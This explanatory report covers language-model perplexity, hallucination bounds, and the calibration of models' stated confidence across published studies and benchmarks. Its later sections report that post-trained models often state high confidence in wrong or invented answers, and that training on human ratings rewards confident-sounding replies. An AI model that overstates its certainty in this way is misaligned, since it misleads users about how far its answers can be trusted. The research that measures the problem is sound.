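No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero on ordinary text, because writers could often have continued in more than one way. Suppose that after a certain kind of sentence the next token is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A model that knows these rates has an average log score of 0.61, and no other forecast does better. A model that gives A 90% and B 10% scores 0.76. The extra 0.15 is the model's error, and the remaining 0.61 is unavoidable. With p for the true rates and q for the model's probabilities, the general formula is

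average loss = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The left sum is the entropy of the text, and the right sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true rates.

A tester who sees a loss of 0.76 can't tell how much of it is error, because an imperfect model on fairly predictable text can have the same loss as a perfect model on less predictable text. Measuring p directly would require many continuations of the same passage, but a long passage usually occurs only once.

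Researchers therefore estimate the floor by extrapolation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fitted a curve to the losses of models of many sizes and estimated a floor of 1.69 for their training text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the same formula to data reconstructed from the original plots and got about 1.82.

### OpenAI's published figures

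On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave internal log-perplexity figures for the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The Hindustan Times reported that the test text is a fixed, held-out snapshot of OpenAI's own code. The figures are for base models, before post-training. Microsoft then tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same text. The table adds the average probability per token, assuming the figures use natural logarithms.

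| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | Ability Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% | none given |
| OpenAI model behind its mathematics results | about 0.76 | 47% | solving open problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | not yet known |

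A rise from 40% to 47% per token makes a large difference over a whole passage because the probabilities multiply. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

Pachocki argues that new abilities emerge mainly as perplexity falls. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

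He lists four weaknesses. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Perplexity also leaves out progress made after the text-prediction stage, including step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Finally, nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. On OpenAI's code, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 59% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, but only 29% if it were 0.2.

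### Does lower perplexity mean a more capable model?

The best evidence that perplexity captures only part of a model's ability comes from OpenAI's series. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, points out that the graph shows little difference in log-perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from post-training and reasoning. Log-perplexity then fell steeply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and fell further with the next internal model.

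Pachocki also matched particular scores to particular abilities only afterwards. He says it was not clear in advance what would appear at each level, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted it. Since larger models, better data and better post-training tended to arrive together, a handful of models from one company can't show which of these improvements produced a new ability.

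Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much progress perplexity misses. He used the base model's log-perplexity and the release date to predict scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, models still gained 6.9 points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so by this estimate about half of the progress would continue even if perplexity stopped falling. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov doubts that the result would necessarily carry over to closed models or to a world with a perplexity cap. A cap would give developers a strong reason to put more effort into post-training.

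Testing on code raises another difficulty, because newer models train more on code and so could improve on OpenAI's test faster than they improve in general. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training text was different. Ivanov found much the same trend whether he tested models on code, web pages or other text, all written after the models' training data ended. That weakens the objection for recent open models, but he didn't test OpenAI's.

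Differences between tokenizers are an easier problem to solve. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that they make perplexity unsuitable as a safety limit, and that testers should instead check what models do in isolated environments. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer, which makes its 0.819 directly comparable, and suggests bits per byte for other companies. Bits per byte would give companies a common unit, but they would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on. O'Shei also claims that prediction scores don't track real-world risk cleanly, but gives no data for this, although Ivanov's result offers some support.

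Low perplexity doesn't guarantee accuracy, even on a single task. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence every time. A model that is right 80% of the time but always 99% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.93, while one that is right 70% of the time with 70% confidence has 0.61. Choosing the lower score would select the less accurate model. The log score penalizes the first model's overconfidence, as intended, but someone who only needs correct answers would prefer that model.

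Averaging over a long text can hide a serious error too. Suppose a model has to copy 1,000 binary digits, and it gives the correct digit a probability of almost 100% for each of the first 999 but only 1% for the last. The copy will almost certainly be wrong, yet the log-perplexity is only about 0.005. Veličković and colleagues prove that such cases must exist for any model that can confidently copy arbitrarily long strings, provided it belongs to a wide class of transformers, the design behind most language models. They found the pattern in a small model trained on copying and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

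### When training on this loss produces calibrated probabilities

The log score is proper, so a model that minimized it perfectly would assign every token its true probability and would be calibrated. Real models don't minimize it perfectly, but *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran, 2023) shows that a model is close to calibrated under a much weaker condition, which is that no simple, smooth adjustment of its probabilities would lower its loss by much.

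Suppose a model gives certain tokens a 30% probability of coming next, but they do so only 20% of the time. The average log score for whether such a token appears is 0.526, and changing every 30% to 20% lowers it to 0.500. If training has already made every improvement of this kind, no such systematic error remains. The model's predictions may still carry very little information, like those of the forecaster who says 30% every day.

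The proof for the Brier score uses the gambler who bets against the forecasts with stakes that change no faster than the forecasts do. Say the gambler stakes s(p) when the forecast is p, with s between −1 and 1, and wins c on average. The forecaster can use these bets as a correction by changing each forecast from p to p + c·s(p). With y for the outcome, the new average score is

E[(y − p − c·s(p))²] = E[(y − p)²] − 2c² + c²E[s(p)²] ≤ E[(y − p)²] − c²

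The correction lowers the Brier score by at least c², where c is the smooth calibration error. An error of 0.05 therefore means that a simple correction would improve the score by at least 0.0025. If a corrected forecast falls below 0 or above 1, replacing it with the nearer limit only improves it. Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran also prove the converse, that a small calibration error leaves little to gain from such a correction. They give a version for the log score in which the correction acts on the log-odds.

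The theorem doesn't prove that any particular language model meets the condition. The reason to expect that large models do is that a few extra layers could make such a correction, so a well-trained large network should already have learned it. This argument is plausible for a base model tested on text like its training text, but weaker when the model has memorized its training data, because an adjustment that gains nothing on the training text may still help on new text. It doesn't cover post-training with a different objective.

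### From tokens to the meaning of an answer

Calibrated token probabilities don't automatically give calibrated answers. A model can answer a question about France's capital with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of the answer is spread over these wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) estimates this probability by sampling many answers to the same question and grouping those that mean the same thing. The share of samples in the largest group is the model's confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time.

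They found that base models were well calibrated in this sense on question-answering tasks, although nobody had trained them for it. Their explanation extends the argument about simple adjustments. Suppose a model gives the answer "Lyon" too often, counting all wordings. To correct this, it would have to lower the probability of every wording from the first token of the answer onwards. If the model can already predict, before it starts writing, how often it will end up at each answer, that adjustment is easy and training should have made it.

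If the explanation is right, calibration should fail when the model can't predict its answer in advance. In the experiments, step-by-step reasoning broke semantic calibration, as expected if the model can't predict where its reasoning will lead. Post-training by reinforcement learning also broke it. These successful predictions support the explanation more strongly than good calibration alone would, but they don't show what happens inside the model. Sampling answers is only one way to measure confidence in a whole answer, and the result doesn't cover the percentages a model writes out.

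### Why good text prediction still produces false statements

Training on text teaches a model how likely people are to write something, which is different from how likely it is to be true. If 80% of relevant passages repeat a popular myth, a model that predicts them well will repeat it too. Even when every statement in the training text is true, some calibrated models will still generate false ones, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

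Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. The theorem assumes that each training document contains at most one such fact. Calibration here means that statements the model generates with similar probability are, as a group, as common in real text as in the model's output.

The share of facts in the training text that appear there exactly once estimates the chance that the next document will contain a fact not found in that text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. If the share is 20%, about 20% of new documents will contain an unseen fact. A calibrated model must therefore put roughly 20% of its probability on statements that weren't in its training text. The model can't distinguish the true statements from the false, and there are vastly more false ones, so almost all of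 that 20% goes to false statements.

With at least 99% probability over the choice of training documents, the bound is

false rate ≥ m − c − 300·(F/H) − 7/√n

where m is the share of facts seen once, c is the model's miscalibration, F/H is the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones, and n is the number of documents. Take a million documents, 20% of facts seen once, a miscalibration of 0.05 and 100,000 false possibilities for every true one. The model must then generate false statements at least 14% of the time.

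The bound doesn't cover errors about facts that appear many times in the training text, such as the titles of well-known books, or facts that follow a rule, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong, so such errors must have other causes.

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general bound by comparing generation with classification. Suppose someone shows the model a mixture of statements, half drawn from true text and half drawn at random from a set of E plausible false ones. The model's probabilities can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/E. If this classifier is wrong at a rate e, and V is the number of valid statements, then

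false rate ≥ 2e − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model generates the accepted statements and how often they occur in real text. It is a calibration error at a single threshold. It should be small after training, because otherwise scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down could lower the loss.

The proof counts the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Every false statement it accepts has a probability above 1/E, so the share of false statements accepted is less than the probability that the model generates one of them. The valid statements it rejects make up a share of real text that differs by at most δ from the model's total probability for rejected statements. Valid statements account for at most V/E of that probability, since there are V of them with at most 1/E each, and false statements account for the rest. The two shares add up to 2e, because false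 statements and real text each make up half of the mixture, so the model generates false statements with probability at least 2e − V/E − δ. If the classifier is wrong 15% of the time, δ is 0.02 and false statements far outnumber valid ones, the model generates false statements at least about 28% of the time.

The 2025 bound also applies to answers to questions, and to training text that contains replies such as "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In the paper's example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew.

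These theorems are narrower than the title of the 2023 paper suggests. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang point out that a program never states a falsehood if it answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise says "I don't know". The bound allows this because the program isn't a calibrated predictor of text. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior, although they argue that common tests discourage it by rewarding guesses. The bounds apply to text sampled with the model's own probabilities, so they don't directly cover a system that always picks the most likely token or looks facts up.

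The assumption that facts are arbitrary is also questionable. A person's name or profession gives some clue to their age and country, and a model that uses such clues can do better than the bound in the simplest version of the 2023 theorem. In the 2025 version, the strength of the bound depends on which false statements the comparison set includes. Obvious nonsense is easy to reject, so including a lot of it lowers the classifier's error rate and weakens the bound.

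Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted trade-off on simple word-sequence models and small transformers, using artificial data in which they controlled how many facts appeared only once. Models trained on data with more of these facts made more false statements. The researchers then deliberately worsened calibration by repeating as few as 5% of the training examples, which cut false statements by up to 40%.

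## How well a language model's confidence matches its correct answers

When questions have an answer key, a tester can use it to check a language model's answers. To measure calibration, the tester also needs a confidence figure for each answer. There are four common ways to get one, and they can give different figures for the same answer.

### Four ways to measure confidence

Suppose a tester asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model answers Canberra.

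The tester can list lettered options, such as (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra and (C) Melbourne, and look up the probability the model gives the token "B". This takes a single query, but many companies don't reveal token probabilities. The method works poorly when the model answers in its own words, because the probability spreads over many wordings. It also fails when the model reasons before answering. Once the model has written "so it must be B", the next "B" is almost certain, even if the reasoning was bad. Michael and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiments.

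Another method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability the model assigns to "A". Researchers call this probability P(True). The method works however the answer is worded, because the two options stay the same. It requires a second query, access to token probabilities, and usually some solved examples in the prompt. Its main weakness is that the model has to judge an answer that was already probable enough for it to generate.

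The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Any chatbot can state its confidence, but it tends to give round numbers, and the wording of the request can influence them. In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues told models that 25 means a random guess among four options. On questions meant to be unknowable, the stronger models tended to say 25%, although they were right far more than a quarter of the time. Michael's group compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The token probabilities were usually higher and slightly less well calibrated, though the models had reasoned before answering.

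The tester can also ask the question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 8 out of 10 answers are Canberra, the confidence is 80%. This method requires no access to token probabilities, but it takes many queries and a way to decide which answers mean the same thing. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

How the tester produces the repeated answers also matters. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested 29 small language models, with at most 12 billion parameters each, on 7,731 facts such as where a person died. They worded each statement in five ways and took the answer the model rated most likely under each wording. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, agreement among the five answers had a Brier score of 0.153, hardly better than the 0.155 for the model's probability under a single wording.

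Agreement probably did badly here because it ignores how close each decision was. A model that gives Canberra a probability of only 55% under every wording still has 100% agreement. Kissling and colleagues got much better results by adding up the probabilities of the matching answers and dividing by five. If four wordings give Canberra with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and the fifth gives Sydney, agreement is 80% but the weighted figure is 60%. For Qwen3.5-9B, weighting lowered the Brier score to 0.095. The calibration error, measured with groups of equal size, was 0.034, compared with 0.114 for a single wording. This comparison is not quite fair, because the combined methods scored whichever of the five answers had the lowest probability.

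Random sampling avoids the problem, since a model that gives Canberra a 55% probability will produce it in only about 55% of samples. This may be why agreement worked well for base models in experiments by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues.

### Anthropic's 2022 study

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early study. Researchers at Anthropic tested four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, almost entirely before post-training.

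When the prompt labeled the answer options with letters, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the answer tokens were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including logic problems that were difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

The results depended heavily on the format of the question. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Showing the model twenty solved examples didn't fix this. To use "none of the above" properly, a model has to judge whether any of the other answers is correct, rather than just compare them with each other.

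The researchers then used P(True) to have models judge their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers.

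Finally, they trained models to estimate from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. The largest model's estimates were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The estimates also changed with information in the prompt. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's estimated chance of answering correctly rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the one in Idaho.

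On new kinds of task, the estimates were less reliable. After training on trivia alone, the largest model had a higher AUROC on arithmetic than on trivia (0.93 against 0.86) but a worse Brier score (0.194 against 0.151). It generally gave higher probabilities to the sums it got right than to those it got wrong, but the probabilities did not match how often it was right. On a missing-word task, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything and had a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have had by always giving 50%. Training on all the tasks lowered the Brier scores to 0.042 for arithmetic and 0.108 for word prediction.

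### Stated confidence in newer models

Recent studies mostly measure stated confidence, because most people use models that have been through post-training, which can distort token probabilities. Michael's group preregistered its study of eleven models, committing to an analysis plan in advance. Overall, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. Results for four of the six question sets, averaged over the eleven models, show that these overall figures depend on the mix of questions.

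| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| Reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| Logic problems from the LSAT, a US law school entrance exam | 59% | 84% | +25 points |

In another set, each model estimated how likely ready-made answers were to be correct, after the prompt presented them as the model's own. About 52% of the answers were correct. OpenAI's o3 gave an average estimate of 54%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave 96%.

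Confidence also depends on when the tester asks for it. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they answered a question. The tests included 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. Kale also had native speakers of Marathi, a language of western India, write 201 questions about local events. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

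| Questions | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.472 |
| Local Marathi questions | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

Answering first usually helped. In mathematics, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.79. But on logic puzzles Claude's calibration got worse after it answered, perhaps because a long chain of reasoning made a wrong answer look convincing. Part of the overconfidence in mathematics and logic may come from the experiment, because Kale limited answers to 450 tokens, which is short for a hard problem, and didn't include the limit in the prompts asking for confidence.

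Translating the English questions into Marathi changed the ECE only slightly, by at most about 0.05. Calibration was much worse on the local questions than on trivia in either language. This suggests that a model's knowledge of a subject affects calibration more than the language of the question does, although Kale points out that the local questions also differed from the translated ones in other ways.

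Kale also had two people sort 200 wrong answers by type of error. Answers containing invented facts averaged 84% confidence beforehand and still averaged 76% afterwards. A user who relied on stated confidence would have missed many of them.

### Is overconfidence on hard questions an artefact?

The models in Michael's study were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect and have long observed it in people. Part of the effect can be an artefact of sorting questions by difficulty after seeing the results.

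Suppose a model takes many ten-question tests, gives 70% confidence for every answer, and has a 70% chance of getting each one right, so it is perfectly calibrated. By chance, it will get five right on some tests and nine on others. If a researcher calls the tests with five right hard and those with nine right easy, the model will look 20 points overconfident on the hard tests and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones.

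Chance of this kind can't explain the LSAT results. With 86 problems, chance would typically move a score by about 5 percentage points, but the models were overconfident by 25. A second artefact can appear however long the test is. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a test and a 50% chance in the other, but can't distinguish the two kinds of question. If it assigns 70% confidence to every answer, it is calibrated overall, because 70% of its answers are right. But it is 20 points overconfident on the hard half and 20 points underconfident on the easy half, even if the researcher sorted the questions in advance.

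A fair test therefore needs questions whose difficulty is fixed in advance and visible to the model. Michael's group designed LifeEval, a life-expectancy test, to meet both conditions. Each prompt sets the difficulty by specifying whether the model's guess at the age of death must be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probabilities come from life tables, so luck in the outcomes does not affect the results.

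The hard–easy effect was still there. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% when the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, it was 80.5% when the real probability was 92.0%. Random errors could account for some of this, since an estimate that should be 10% has more room to be too high than too low. But sorting alone can't produce the effect here, because the prompt contained all the information needed to judge the difficulty.

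Models varied widely in how much their overconfidence rose with difficulty. Michael's group measured this as a slope, defining difficulty as 1 minus the success rate of the best possible guess. A slope of 1 means roughly that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that it responds fully. The slope was 1.00 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.73 for ordinary chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

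Some reasoning models may have done well because they remembered the life tables. A language model that judged their explanations found strong evidence of this in about 71% of answers from both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Memory can't fully explain the results, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a slope of 0.18 on the 692 answers with no such evidence. Recalling the right table is also a valid way to give a user a calibrated probability.

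The LSAT problems show the same pattern across models. Four of the eleven models got more than 95% right, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven got 37% right on average, with an average confidence of 78%. Their accuracy was 59 points below that of the first four, but their confidence was only 16 points lower. A question's difficulty depends on the model, and the weaker models' confidence apparently didn't reflect how hard these problems were for them.

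### Are more accurate models better calibrated?

If models are most overconfident on questions they find hard, a more accurate model should usually be better calibrated on the same test. On ConfidenceBench, more accurate models did tend to have lower ECE, with a correlation of about −0.8 between accuracy and ECE across 15 models. Each model answered the benchmark's 200 private questions three times. The questions cover spatial reasoning, mathematics, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out. The table gives some of the results.

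| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration are only loosely related. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate, but Gemini's calibration error was twice as large. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was less accurate than most of the leading models but had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than any of them. Five models had a Brier score worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

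ffrench-Constant and colleagues also emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This particular comparison is weaker. They base it on the Brier score, where Claude Opus 4.6 leads only before rounding and which also depends on discrimination. Opus has a lower ECE than Gemini too, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

An earlier study, *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024), found no clear link between accuracy and calibration. It tested the answer-token probabilities of 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most were clearly overconfident, and the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21. With only 14 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so a moderately strong link remains possible. The more accurate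 models' probabilities did separate right answers from wrong ones better, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, had an average AUROC of 0.86. Together, the two studies suggest that this separation improves as models get better, while calibration depends more on how developers trained the model and how testers measure confidence.

The most widely reported calibration errors are for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Scale AI, which helped create the test, calculates them by squaring the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the company's results as of February 2026. The table's last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error.

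| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 89% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 84% |

A model's accuracy plus its calibration error gives a rough upper limit on its average stated confidence, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error. The limit is 81% for GPT-5 Pro and 84% for the much weaker Nova Pro. GPT-5 Pro's calibration error is 31 points lower than Nova Pro's, but almost all of that difference could be due to more correct answers rather than lower confidence. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has since reported an accuracy of 55.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but did not report a calibration error.

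The exam's organisers also removed questions that leading models of the time could answer. This makes those models look more overconfident than they are, just as picking the low-scoring tests does, but it affects newer models less.

Calibration error on this exam does not measure how often a model makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right but always states 0% has an error of 100%.

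### How far can testers trust the answer key?

Every model can be checked against the same answer key, and even a short key can be useful. Plaut and colleagues used 20 questions with known answers to choose a confidence level below which a model should decline to answer. Declining below that level substantially improved scores when each wrong answer lost one or two points, even though the models' probabilities were miscalibrated.

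But answer keys contain mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's organisers partly replicated this finding.

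Errors in a test's answer key make models look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence for each of 100 answers, and 80 of them are right. If the key is wrong on 16% of the questions, about 13 right answers count as mistakes, so the model appears 13 points overconfident even though it is perfectly calibrated. A model that gives 40% confidence and is right 40% of the time would appear only about 6 points overconfident. Errors in the key therefore lower the scores of the most accurate models the most, except where a model's wrong answer matches the wrong key.

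Testers can use the models' answers to find questions whose answer key may be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had got right, and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. This method misses any wrong key that matches a mistake the models commonly make.

Some questions have more than one defensible answer. One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam requires an assumption about how many load cycles a metal part must survive. The answer key uses 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, and an answer based on it gets no credit. A model's 60% confidence in the key's answer might reflect reasonable uncertainty about what the question means.

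Even a perfect answer key only records whether an answer is right. Unlike the life tables in LifeEval, it doesn't give the probability that a well-informed person would have assigned, so a tester needs many questions to detect miscalibration. Using a key also limits the test to questions that somebody can already answer.

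## How training on feedback changes calibration

Developers can use known outcomes to improve a system's probabilities as well as to test them. The easiest way is recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities using a correction fitted to past outcomes and leaves the system unchanged. Post-training changes the system itself, and whether calibration gets better or worse depends largely on what the training rewards.

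### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, works on the log-odds of a probability, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The corrected probability p′ satisfies

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

An analyst chooses the a and b that give the best log score on past predictions with known outcomes. If a is above 1, it pushes probabilities away from 50%, and if it is between 0 and 1, it pulls them toward 50%. The constant b raises or lowers them all.

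Temperature scaling is a similar method for neural networks that choose among several answers. The network computes a score zᵢ for each answer, and the method divides every score by a constant T before turning the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the network less confident. With two possible answers, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0.

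Suppose a system forecasts 70% and the correction uses a = √3, or about 1.73, and b = 0. The odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and their logarithm is 0.85. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of 81%. The same correction lowers 30% to 19% and leaves 50% unchanged. Moving from 70% to 81% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

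As long as a is positive, the correction is strictly increasing, so the cases keep their order and AUROC and resolution don't change. All the improvement in the Brier score comes from better calibration. Recalibration can show that 70% forecasts come true 81% of the time, but not which of them will fail.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception when there are more than two answers. It never changes which answer to a question is most likely, but it can change how questions rank by their top probability. Suppose one question has probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and another has 48%, 26% and 26%. The first has the higher top probability, but with T = 0.5 the top probabilities become 51% and 63%, so the second ranks higher.

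### What recalibration gains on AI forecasts

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, used a = √3 for a forecasting system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They took the value from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to their own test. On settled questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, the correction improved the Brier score of the average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the correction to other questions in the same test gave 0.1071. Fitting it to a different set of forecasting questions gave 0.1104, about half that improvement.

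Metaculus, a forecasting platform, found an average improvement of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions when it applied Platt scaling to the forecasts of AI systems in two of its tournaments.

Gains of this size can change the result of a close comparison. A system that Phan and colleagues tested on 177 settled Metaculus questions scored 0.0999, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling lowered the system's score to 0.0934, which beat the crowd's uncorrected forecasts. Alur and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should correct both sides.

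They also suggest that language models hedge toward 50% because of post-training on human ratings. Their results don't isolate that cause, because averaging the forecasts of forecasters who hold different evidence also tends to produce a forecast that is too cautious. The superforecasters' combined forecasts on ForecastBench also needed to be moved away from 50%. The best multiplier was 1.72 for them and 2.27 for the AI system, so the AI system may have hedged more, but hedging was not unique to language models.

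### Why post-training can damage calibration

Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and a model can't tell which cases are which. Training on the log score leads it to give A 70% and B 30%. Now suppose training switches to reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Sampling A 70% of the time and B 30% earns an average reward of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while always answering A earns 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A toward 100%. At 100%, the model is right 70% of the time instead of 58%, but its token probabilities, read as confidence, are 30 points overconfident.

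This reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so nothing in the training keeps stated confidence accurate. Training on human ratings may even distort it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model, a network that imitates their ratings, learns this preference. The chat format may also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

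The best-known evidence of damage to calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints. They compare the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters A to D on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and clearly less well calibrated after it. Recent reports from the large developers leave out calibration, so most of the newer evidence comes from smaller open models.

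That evidence mostly agrees with the GPT-4 plots. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their sampling experiments found that post-training can break semantic calibration. The miscalibrated post-trained models were typically overconfident, although those that reasoned step by step were underconfident on grade-school math.

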